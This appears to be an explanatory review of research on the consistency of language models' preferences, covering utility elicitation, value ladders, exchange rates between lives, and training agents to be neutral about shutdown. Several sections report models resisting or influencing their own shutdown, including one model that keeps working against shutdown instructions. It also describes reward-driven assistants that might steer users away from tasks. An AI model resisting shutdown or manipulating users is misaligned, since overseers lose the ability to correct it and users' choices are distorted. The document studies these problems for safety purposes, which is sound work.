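Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should often aim for less than full consistency. One reason is that a fully consistent assistant may not be faithful to what people want. If someone has no settled preference between two careers, an assistant with a complete ranking could keep nudging them towards one. Another reason is safety, because agents that maximize a utility function over everything may have an incentive to gain power or avoid shutdown.

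A general assistant can be modeled on a tool, which pursues one goal in one setting and has no aims beyond it. An obvious way to build such an assistant is to give it a reward R(s, c) that depends on both the situation s and the current task or context c. But an assistant that adds up this reward over time will also care about which tasks it gets. Suppose an hour of formatting earns it 10 points and an hour of debugging earns it 4. Its preferences are consistent, but they give it a reason to talk the user out of debugging.

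The proposed remedy is local completeness. The assistant ranks all the ways to spend an hour debugging, and does the same for formatting, but has a preference gap between any hour of debugging and any hour of formatting. It then works hard at its current task without steering the user toward another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale, and that it may be unnecessary for systems with narrow limits on their time and resources. Agents that take on day-long tasks have looser limits, so this exception may not cover them.

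A tester who accepts this standard should check each role separately and not expect one ranking to cover them all. But roles that share a resource, such as a computing budget, need a common exchange rate, or the agent will waste some of the resource, as Alice wasted her apples.

### Absolute constraints

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, would give up a different condition. He proposes training agents never to do certain things, such as killing people, however much good might come of it. The agent scores each act on how far it would violate the agent's duties and how much value it would produce, and considers value only when acts tie on duty. Taken literally, this rule violates continuity and would paralyse the agent, since even driving to the supermarket carries some risk of killing someone. Barrington therefore rounds the expected duty score so very small risks count as zero.

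The rounding makes the agent violate independence. In his example, someone points a revolver at a woman, with a bullet in one of its 100 chambers:

| | Loaded chamber (1%) | Empty chamber (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the trigger | She dies | She gets a fright |
| Don't pull | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

If the agent knew that the chamber was loaded, it shouldn't pull the trigger, because it has a duty not to kill. If it knew that the chamber was empty, it still shouldn't pull, because it would have no reason to frighten her. But if it doesn't know, and it treats a 1% risk as zero, only value is left to consider, and it should pull if enough lives are at stake.

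Barrington replies that such an agent isn't failing by its own standards, because it has standards other than value. He also doubts that training would gradually remove the constraint, since developers could penalize the risk itself. For example, an agent that prescribed a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient would lose reward even if the patient recovered. He reports no experiments of his own.

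Barrington acknowledges another weakness of rounding. An agent could accept a hundred separate 1% risks of killing someone, because each rounds to zero. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person dies is 63%. He suggests rounding more finely as the agent takes more risks. A tester can check for this problem by offering the same risks one at a time and then as a bundle.

### Preference gaps as protection against resisting shutdown

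Thornley wants agents to have preference gaps so that they don't resist being switched off. An agent with complete preferences lacks a preference between a short run and a long one only when they tie exactly. The agent then has a reason to avoid shutdown if the long run becomes slightly better, or to seek it if the short run does. An agent with a preference gap between the two runs still lacks a preference after such changes.

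He proposes that an agent should have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. In practice, the agent would choose a length at random and then do as well as it could in a run of that length. The gaps in its preferences would be more extreme than ordinary ones, because no improvement, however large, would close them.

With some further conditions, Thornley proves that such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. If options X and Y both leave the same set of lengths L possible, it chooses X over Y whenever

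Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l), summed over every length l in L

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if shutdown comes after length l. A test question about summarizing a legal case shows the effect. The model can leave its chances of shutdown as they are, or spend effort on staying switched on for longer, which lowers the quality of its summary:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
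|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 65% chance, score 3 | 35% chance, score 9 | 5.10 |
| Spend effort on staying on | 25% chance, score 1 | 75% chance, score 7 | 5.50 |

A model that maximizes its expected score will put effort into changing the probabilities. A neutral model compares 3 + 9 with 1 + 7 and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### How the training works and what it has achieved

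Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents to behave this way by having them repeat the same task many times. In the simplest version, an agent collects coins on a small grid and can press a button that delays shutdown. On run i, a coin of value c earns a reward of

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here k is the number of available lengths, a is how many times the agent has already chosen its current length, m is the most it could collect at that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, the agent's reward on the second run is multiplied by about 0.95 if it repeats its first choice and by about 1.05 if it switches. Because the agent can't remember its earlier runs, it can't alternate, and the best it can do is choose at random.

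Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, found that simple agents learned the intended behaviour on such grids. Cullen and colleagues extended the result to neural networks facing grids they had not seen in training. These networks varied their run lengths and collected over 10% more of the coins available at their chosen length than conventionally trained networks. They may have done better because random choices kept them from memorizing the training grids.

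Results for language models are more mixed. In October 2026 the team published new tests on four open-weight models, because it had found that the order of the options partly drove its earlier results. The retrained models chose between early and late shutdown far more randomly, and still almost always picked the better piece of work for the time they had chosen. On questions unlike those in training, such as the one about the legal case, they spent effort on influencing shutdown in 66% to 93% of answers, compared with 86% to 98% after conventional training. All four improved but were still far from neutral. The tests also only asked the models questions about shutdown and gave them no real chance to prevent it.

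The change doesn't seem to be just added noise. When influencing shutdown brought only a small gain, one model, Qwen3-14B, chose to influence it in 45% of answers, down from 62% before any retraining. Noise alone would have moved the figure towards 50%, not below it.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields a hundred. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always gets a hundred. Increasing the long run's yield would make the neutral agent's loss arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues score both agents as fully useful because they measure usefulness relative to the chosen run length. They acknowledge that this isn't what people usually mean by the word.

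Thorstad also questions whether agents need this protection. A request to shut down is a sign that continuing may do harm, so an agent that cares about people's wishes has a reason to comply. But Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that don't care about those wishes, such as one that wants only to make paperclips. Whether the loss of performance is worth accepting depends on how likely developers are to build such an agent by accident.

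The experiments that Thorstad reviews give some support to each side. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models a set of maths problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Three of the most capable models kept working 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time.

### A standard for each condition

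A reasonable minimum is to require that an agent have no circular preferences within a role and never accept a loss it could have foreseen. The other conditions depend on what the agent is for, so developers should write down any intended gaps and constraints before testing starts, so that failures are harder to explain away afterwards. The table applies only if the tester has already repeated the questions often enough to rule out noise.

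| Condition | What a failure shows | When to count it as a defect |
|---|---|---|
| No circle containing a strict preference | No ranking fits the choices, however one fills the gaps | Almost always, unless the options differed in a way the tester missed |
| Never choosing something worse than an option already turned down | The agent can lose out through its own choices | When the agent knew which offers were coming; otherwise it may only have lacked information |
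| Transitivity, including ties | There is a circle, or the tester has mistaken a gap for a tie | When there is a circle, or when the agent's job needs a full ranking |
| Completeness | The agent has not ranked some pairs of options | When it must trade those options off against each other; not when developers intended the gap |
| Independence | The agent's choice between two gambles depends on a part they share | When its job is to maximize an average result; not when an intended limit on risk explains the choice |
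| Continuity | The agent gives some outcome absolute priority | When nobody intended that priority, or when tiny risks paralyse the agent |
| The same trade-offs in every role | The agent's values change with its task | When the roles share a budget or another resource |

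## Eliciting a model's preferences and fitting a utility function

Before testers can apply any of these conditions, they need to know what the model prefers. They usually ask it thousands of either-or questions, then calculate a score for each option so that the scores fit the answers as closely as possible. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 language models, and Zhou and Ackerman later reused the procedure on newer ones.

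### Asking the questions

The tester first writes a list of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues used 500, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. The descriptions don't specify the rest of the world, so the model has to make assumptions about it. A model that assumed doctors had already cured cancer would place little value on the news of a cure. Two models with the same preferences may therefore score outcomes differently because their assumptions differ.

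The tester then has to choose which pairs to ask about, because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 of them, or 7%. They started with random pairs, calculated provisional scores, and then concentrated on pairs of outcomes that had nearly equal scores and few comparisons so far. These pairs are the most informative, since a tester can already predict whether a model prefers $500,000 to an asteroid impact and learns little by asking.

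In each forced-choice question, the tester presents two outcomes, asks which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and allows only "A" or "B" as a reply. The tester asks each question ten times in each order. Suppose a model picks a kayak over a coffee mug nine times out of ten when the kayak comes first, and seven times out of ten when it comes second. The estimated probability of choosing the kayak is then 16 out of 20, or 0.8. This estimate has a standard error of about nine percentage points, but each outcome appears in about 36 pairs, so many of the errors cancel out.

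GPT-4o's choices between money and a car show why testers need to ask each question in both orders. It chose $10,000 over a car and a car over $1,000 in both orders, but when offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models forced to choose express indifference by giving a fixed answer. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into an even split, and this made the fitted scores better at predicting other choices for a wide range of models. But an even split could also be a preference gap, which testers can detect by offering steadily better versions of one option (a value ladder).

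Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether wording and labels affect the scores. They repeated the procedure on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with rephrased questions, with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and in the middle of long programming tasks. The scores remained highly correlated throughout. These changes were all meant to preserve the question's meaning, so the results don't show what happens when a model understands the question differently from the tester.

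### Turning answers into scores

No single ranking can reproduce answers that vary from one attempt to the next. Researchers therefore fit a random utility model, in which each choice depends on fixed scores plus random noise. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues used, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the value of each outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

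P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Say that the kayak has a mean of 0.9, the mug has a mean of 0.1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The denominator is then 1, and the predicted probability is Φ(0.8), or about 0.79, close to the observed 0.8. A computer adjusts all the means and variances together until the predictions match the answers as closely as possible.

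The Bradley–Terry model is simpler. It gives each option one score s and no variance of its own:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y)))

In the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 1.3 between two options' scores gives a probability of about 0.79 that the higher-scoring one is picked. The odds multiply along a chain. If an AI model picks x over y at odds of 4 to 1, and y over z at 3 to 1, it should pick x over z at 12 to 1, or 92% of the time. Bradley–Terry is also easy to extend. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* describes a Bradley–Terry ranking of models' values with an extra term for questions whose phrasing favours one side.

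Neither model can represent circular preferences. If the assistant with its three plans makes each of its circular choices 80% of the time, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the plans equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. Anyone who saw only the scores would think the assistant was indifferent.

The tester therefore has to check the fit on random pairs that were not used to calculate the scores. The held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model usually picked the outcome with the higher score. It was 92.0% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random.

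### What "more coherent with scale" meant

Mazeika and colleagues reported that preferences become more coherent as models grow in scale. They measured scale by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and coherence in several ways:

| Property | What they measured | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Average share of answers that went to the more popular option in a pair | 0.87 |
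| Transitivity | Probability that three outcomes form a circle, on a logarithmic scale | −0.79 |
| Fit of one utility function | Held-out accuracy | 0.76 |
| Expected utility, probabilities stated | Average error in the scores of lotteries | −0.87 |
| Expected utility, probabilities left to the model | Average error in the scores of uncertain events | −0.68 |

Models that scored higher on MMLU gave more decisive answers and had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A single set of utility scores also predicted their choices better, and they valued gambles closer to the average value of the possible outcomes. The comparison is between different finished models, which also differ in their training data and post-training, and nobody followed one model as it grew. Some of the trend may also come from better reading comprehension, since a model that misunderstands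 the questions will answer erratically whatever it prefers.

The first measure has little to do with completeness in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because a model could be decisive about nearly every pair and still have preference gaps in the rest, and a forced choice gives it no way to decline. The simulated random model scored 58.7% rather than 50%, because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly. GPT-4o scored 90.3%.

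About 2.5% of GPT-4o's triples were circular, and the rate fell below 1% for the largest models. These rates are low, but with 500 outcomes, even a 1% rate would mean about 207,000 circular triples.

For the expected-utility test, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a separate score to each lottery. If $100 has a score of 0.6 and $0 a score of −0.4, an even chance of either should score 0.1, so a fitted score of 0.3 counts as an error of 0.2. In the harder version, the model had to judge for itself the probability of each result of an event such as an election. The test is demanding because the spacing between Thurstone scores depends on how reliably a model chooses, and this need not match the spacing that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives from the gambles the model accepts.

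The strongest of the 23 models date from 2024. Zhou and Ackerman tested seven newer models, and held-out accuracy was at least 88.9% on every topic. The small Qwen3.5-9B averaged 93.6% and the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 93.4%, so the measure no longer distinguishes models by size.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed result concerned the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between saving different numbers of terminally ill people from different countries. They then fitted a curve for each country X,

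U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

where N is the number of people saved, and worked out how many lives in one country had the same score as one life in another. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The AI safety researcher Olli Järviniemi objected that this sounds like a prediction about what GPT-4o would do. A reader might expect the model to advise sacrificing ten Americans to save one Japanese person in a military conflict, or to accept ten times as many workplace deaths at a company it ran if the employees were American. Researchers could test such predictions by putting the model in simulations of these situations. The study instead fitted two layers of curves to one-letter answers, which Järviniemi considered very little evidence about what the model would do. A person who rejected the premise of such a question would also have to pick an option,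 and their answer might be unrelated to how they would act.

Exchange rates also call for caution because a model can have an extreme one without a strong preference, if its scores rise little with the number of people saved. Suppose a is 0.1 for both countries, so that saving ten times as many people raises the score by only 0.23. If saving Japanese patients scores 0.23 higher than saving the same number of Americans, the exchange rate is ten to one. But if the variances add up to 1, the model picks the Japanese patients only 59% of the time when the numbers are equal. If a were 1, the same 59% would give a rate of about 1.3 to one.

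Mantas Mazeika, the lead author, replied that several phrasings had given similar results, that the curves fitted very well, and that the team had left out the cases where they didn't. Behavioural economists also routinely use forced choices, and a random utility model treats arbitrary picks as indifference. He argued that values about hypothetical situations matter in themselves, just as hearing someone say they hate the people of some country is worrying even if they never harm anyone. His reply defends the measurement but doesn't establish whether GPT-4o would act on the exchange rate.

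Another critic reran part of the experiment and found that the models might be answering a different question, because the original wording can be read as asking which piece of news is more welcome. News that someone in the United States has survived malaria is partly bad, because it suggests that malaria is spreading there. When the critic stated explicitly that the people in the other option would die, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions.

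Mazeika replied that he had meant the models to judge the state of the world each piece of news implied, but he agreed that the team should have been clearer about whether one outcome excluded the other. He also accepted that the models have no single utility function, since letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. The rates are best read as describing quick answers to one kind of question.

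### Asking for numbers and for decisions

Asking a model for numbers directly doesn't avoid the problem. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied numerical judgements such as how much a described person would pay for an item. Six models' answers about flights, apartments and hotels were too far from the best-fitting utility function for any single function to summarize them faithfully. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so this doesn't contradict the high accuracy for their own choices. But it matters for any agent that uses such estimates to shop for a user.

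Another objection, raised in *Do LLMs Have Desires*, is that people show what they value by working for it, but a model choosing between two descriptions has no opportunity to do so. Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time, but these choices were still hypothetical.

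Testers can also infer a model's preferences from its decisions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results, then worked out which trade-offs would explain the choices, such as how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. These inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

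### Reading preferences from token probabilities

Sampling 20 answers is a slow way to estimate a probability that the model has already calculated. A language model gives every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word, a raw score called a logit. The probability of token i is

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is its logit, τ is a setting called temperature that controls randomness, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If only the answers "A" and "B" count, the probability of "A" is 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)/τ). This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, except that the tester can read the difference directly.

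In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) studied twelve models this way. They read the logits of seven models with public weights and mostly relied on repeated answers for five proprietary ones. Each question offered investment portfolios with a stated average return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The logits from one question always put its portfolios in a single order, so contradictions can appear only between questions.

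To remove the effect of position, they asked each question in both orders and took half the difference between the two logit gaps. Suppose the logit for "A" exceeds the logit for "B" by 2.0 when portfolio X is option A, and by 0.8 when X is option B. The preference for X is then (2.0 − 0.8)/2 = 0.6, and the advantage of being option A is 1.4. A preference of 0.6 corresponds to choosing X 65% of the time. Averaging the probabilities, as Mazeika and colleagues did, would give 60%. The two methods always agree on which option the model prefers, but they can differ on the strength of that preference.

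The completeness index is the total probability that the model gives to the listed answers. Most models scored above 0.96, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758 because about a quarter of its probability went to other tokens. The index measures whether the model answers in the required format, so a model that chose between "A" and "B" at random every time would get a perfect score.

Buchanan and Foster then estimated how much each model dislikes risk, using the utility function

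V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the average return, σ is the standard deviation, both in percent, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve estimates were positive, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Take a safe portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 10% and 30%:

| | Safe portfolio | Risky portfolio | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
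| Qwen 3 8B (β = 0.0031) | 4.6 | 6.9 | Risky |
| Ministral 3 8B (β = 0.0114) | 3.6 | −1.4 | Safe |

But when Buchanan and Foster put the same information in a more compact format, Ministral's β fell to 0.0043, low enough for the formula to favour the risky portfolio. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which means almost no aversion to risk. Someone who delegates investments to these models could get a different portfolio by formatting the request differently.

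The order of the options also had large effects. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models strongly favoured one position. This bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it also affects close decisions. Among the seven open-weight models, position alone never determined the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it did in 14% of the cases that traded return against risk and in 42% of those where the two portfolios were about equally good. When Buchanan and Foster had four models reason before choosing, the effect of position grew in all four.

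In every model, adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others changed the odds between those two, which it should not do. Gemma 4 was the most affected, with an average score on this test that corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds. Comparisons between pairs were far more consistent, and 86% to 100% of the tested triples formed a consistent order. A tester who offers only two options at a time would miss this problem, and agents often choose from longer lists.

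These results cover only single-token answers about portfolios, and Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the same preferences govern longer reasoning. They also retrained one model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and the method closely recovered the intended values. This suggests the method can measure a stable preference when one exists.

### Options nobody asked about

A held-out pair is a new combination of outcomes that already have scores. High accuracy on these pairs shows that the scores predict comparisons the model has not yet made, but it doesn't measure how well they predict choices involving a 501st outcome, which has no score. For example, scores for outcomes involving kayaks and carbon taxes can't be used to work out whether an agent would delete a backup to meet a deadline.

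The accuracy also depends on which outcomes are on the list. If the list includes both asteroid impacts and coffee mugs, random pairs are often easy, so a model can score over 90% even though its choices between similar outcomes contradict each other. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several orderings predicted their models' choices better than a single ordering did. An agent's hardest decisions are usually between similar options, so a tester should report the accuracy for similar pairs separately.

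Predicting choices about new options requires a rule that connects an option's features to its score. Buchanan and Foster's formula does this for any portfolio. When they replaced their carefully selected pairs with random ones from the same range, the estimates of β changed by at most about 12%. But the formula considers only return and risk, so it can't account for whether a portfolio includes a weapons manufacturer.

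A stricter test leaves out whole outcomes instead of pairs. The tester would write down the rule, use it to predict the model's choices about options that appeared in none of the earlier questions, and only then ask the model to choose. For an agent, these choices should come from the work it will do, such as which failing server to repair first, and the questions should look like the requests it will receive.

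## Testing preferences with better and worse versions of the same option

If a model prefers A to B, and A+ is A with more of what makes it attractive, the model should also prefer A+ to B. A tester can predict this without any formula. If the model prefers B to A+, its preferences are circular.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar turned this idea into a large test. They took 100 outcomes from the list Mazeika and colleagues used and built a "value ladder" around each, with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above it. One ladder in the paper's slides is built around a human who is happy for ten minutes. On the bottom rung, the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and on the top rung, they feel a happiness more intense than any they have ever known.

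The team compared each of the seven rungs with 30 fixed statements on other topics, asking every question ten times in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's outcome over one fixed statement as the outcome improved. They tested ten models, six of them both with and without reasoning, making 16 configurations.

### Screening out bad ladders

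A reversal means little if the supposedly better version isn't better. Ajayi and colleagues therefore left out events that can't come in degrees, such as the abolition of the US Electoral College. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions for 146 ladders, and people flagged 35 of these for revision. GPT-5.5 then judged every ladder in three ways:

- It compared all 21 pairs of rungs in both orders. The team dropped 23 ladders because the judge agreed with the intended order less than 95% of the time.
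- It looked for steps that changed something other than the intended property. This removed 22 ladders.
- It ranked the seven versions in shuffled order. The team dropped the 37 ladders on which it made any mistake.

One hundred ladders remained after all three checks. The second check was lenient because the team kept 115 ladders with inconclusive results, while only 9 clearly passed. Some steps may therefore change more than one thing.

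The tested models nevertheless agreed with the intended order, choosing the higher rung 97.3% of the time on average when they directly compared two rungs of the same ladder. Even if every mistake involved neighbouring rungs, they would still have ranked more than 90% of neighbouring pairs correctly. So a model that reverses the order when it compares the rungs with something else is usually contradicting its own ranking.

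### One curve that passes and one that fails

The main score, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves that never fall from one rung to the next. These two invented curves show how many times out of 20 a model chose the ladder's outcome:

| Rung | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Fails | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

The second curve fails because of one answer. A real failure occurred when GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared the happiness ladder with saving an alligator from death. It chose the person's happiness less often when that happiness rose from mild to ordinary, and again when it rose from the level of the person's happiest moment to beyond it.

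A flat curve passes the test, so a model that always saved the alligator would get a perfect score. A falling curve doesn't always mean circular preferences. If the count drops from 19 to 16, the model still prefers both versions to the alternative. Its preferences become circular only if the count drops from above half to below half. Even a smaller drop contradicts the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better of two options must win more often against every rival. The Thurstone model allows this if the better version's value also varies more.

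### Results and the effect of reasoning

On average, 59.5% of curves passed. Scores ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. GLM-4.5 Base has had no post-training, so consistency may come from post-training. But the team scored it from token probabilities, so dips too small to change any of 20 answers may have lowered its score.

Each curve has six steps and fails if any of them is reversed. If reversals were independent and equally likely at every step, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 8% of steps were reversed.

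Models do better on less strict measures. One measure fits the closest curve without reversals and calculates how much of the variation that curve explains. The failing curve above scored 0.997 out of 1, and the average across models was 0.932. A statistical test found an upward trend in 77.2% of curves. Knowing the rung also helped predict held-out choices for 95.1% of model-ladder combinations. The models clearly respond to improvements, but not reliably at every step.

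Reasoning raised the strict score at every size of GPT-5.4, most of all for the smallest model:

| Model | Curves without a reversal, reasoning off → on | Curves with an upward trend, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
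| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

The gains were small for Opus and Nemotron, and GLM's score fell. The share of curves with an upward trend fell for all six models, so part of the improvement may come from flatter curves rather than better-ordered ones. Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest strict score and the fewest curves with a detectable trend.

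The GPT-5.4 runs with reasoning also had tight length limits of 150 tokens for Nano and Mini and 200 for the full model, compared with 3,000 for the other models. Ford and colleagues note that hidden reasoning counts towards the limit for the newer GPT-5.5. If this was also true for GPT-5.4, some answers may have been cut off, and the scores leave out answers that the software couldn't read.

### How much of the failure could be noise

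Suppose two neighbouring rungs both have a true win rate of one half, and all 40 trials, 20 on each rung, are independent. The two rungs have the same number of wins with probability C(40,20)/2⁴⁰, or about 0.125. Otherwise, the higher rung is equally likely to have fewer wins or more, so the probability of a reversal is (1 − 0.125)/2, or about 44%.

A curve of seven such rungs would pass only about 0.2% of the time, even though a model that is indifferent at every rung does not contradict itself. Even if the passing curve above gave the true win rates, new samples of 20 answers would produce a curve without reversals less than half the time. Under these assumptions, a perfectly consistent model could score far below 100%.

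But Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most probable token every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, explains why some variation remains, though short answers usually don't vary much. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of refusals, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the result of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. Whole texts vary more. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with exact repeats at temperature zero.

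Ten trials in the same order are therefore close to one answer counted ten times. For models that answer without reasoning, the 44% figure greatly overstates the role of chance, and most reversals would probably recur in a repeat test. But temperature zero also exaggerates small differences. If a model's underlying probability of choosing the ladder's outcome falls from 51% to 49%, its count in that order can drop from ten out of ten to zero. The test for an upward trend has a related weakness, because it treats ten near-copies of an answer as ten separate pieces of evidence.

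Chance matters more when a model reasons before answering, because a small early difference can change the direction of its reasoning. The temperature setting may also not have taken effect in the GPT-5.4 runs with reasoning. According to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), users cannot set the temperature for the earlier GPT-5. Ajayi and colleagues defined measures that allow for noise, such as one that counts only drops too large to be chance, but published no results for them.

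### Scoring the size of a reversal

A tester can also measure how far a curve turns back on itself. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models three simulated jobs and raised the stakes in five stages. In one job, a support agent could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, at prices that rose to half her monthly pension. Before a correction for noise, their score is

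M = |p₅ − p₁| / (|p₂ − p₁| + |p₃ − p₂| + |p₄ − p₃| + |p₅ − p₄|)

where p₁ to p₅ are the rates at which the model took the action at each stage. A curve that moves in only one direction scores 1. The failing ladder curve above rises by 17 answers and falls by 1, so it scores 16/18, or 0.89. After the correction, which assumes independent trials, it scores 1 because chance alone could easily produce such a small dip.

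With 500 trials per stage, 22 of the 27 combinations of model and job scored at least 0.9. GPT-5.4 recommended the upgrade less often as the price rose, but more often again at the highest price. The scores average over five wordings of each job, which hides the effect of wording. At one stage, rewording alone changed one model's rate by 99 percentage points.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, reached a much less favourable result. They offered eight models points in a game and attached a consequence to one of the choices, such as shutdown or reduced computing power, at 11 levels of intensity. In 45.8% of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, the model's choices changed unsteadily as the intensity rose, and only five combinations showed what the team considered meaningful coherence. But each level had 50 answers, and their definition of a steady change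 made no allowance for noise in a sample of that size. They also counted flat curves as showing no trade-off, whereas the ladder test passes them. A model that doesn't care about being shut down has a flat curve without contradicting itself, so testers should report flat curves separately.

### Comparing prices with exchanges

Prices allow a stricter check, because the sizes of preferences have to add up as well as their directions. In their study of six models, Ford and colleagues asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. In one, the model stated the most that a described person would pay for an item. In the other, it compared two items with listed prices and stated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent. If the first offer is X and the second is Y, that change should equal

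(value of Y − price of Y) − (value of X − price of X)

Suppose a model values flight X at $400 and flight Y at $550, and the flights cost $300 and $360. X is then worth $100 more than its price and Y $190 more, so Y's price could rise by $90 before the traveller stopped preferring it. If the model answers $40 when asked directly how much Y's price could rise, its answers differ by $50, or about 15% of the two flights' average price.

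Each model faced 48 such comparisons and answered every question 15 times. The disagreement was too large to be chance in 41.7% of comparisons for Qwen 3.6 27B and 87.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, with the other models in between. Across models, the two methods gave clearly opposite preferences in 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, so a shopping agent could buy a different flight depending on which method its software used. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals, six out of 48.

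The best-fitting utility function typically differed from the models' answers by 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. Qwen had the largest error for hotels even though it had the fewest detectable disagreements overall. Its answers varied so much that many errors could have been due to chance, so a low count of detected contradictions is not by itself evidence of consistency.

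The models were also inconsistent when the researchers split an improvement, such as a shorter flight, into smaller steps. Their answers for the steps did not add up to their answer for the whole improvement. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gap grew from 8.3% of the price with two steps to 36.2% with sixteen. All six models did worse with eight or sixteen steps than with two, though the test covered only four examples. The price checks also assume that a dollar always matters equally to the person, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget.

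Models show a similar conflict when they price gambles. In *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, four models chose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, and separately set a selling price for each gamble. Their choices conflicted with their prices 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Conflicts were rare when one gamble was better in every respect. This fits the high accuracy within ladders, where options differ mainly in one property, and suggests models have more trouble when they must weigh one property against another.

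### Consistency and model size

Part of this evidence is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' claim that preferences become more coherent with scale. The trends along the ladders predict held-out choices, as their fitted scores do. The reversals are compatible with that good overall fit because neighbouring rungs are much closer in value than most random pairs.

The results are mixed on whether larger models do better. GPT-5.4 Mini had a higher strict score than full-size GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly higher than full-size GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more consistent, but they did not test this.

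Newer models don't always do better. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-4o responded to the intensity of all six consequences, while GPT-5 responded to only three. In the Gemini family, the newer 2.5 Pro responded to all six and the older 1.5 Pro to none.

Three sizes of GPT-5.4 are too few to overturn a correlation across 23 models, especially since flat curves also raise the strict score. Still, the results show that developers can't assume a larger model will have more consistent preferences than a smaller one from the same family.

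## Measuring how large an inconsistency is

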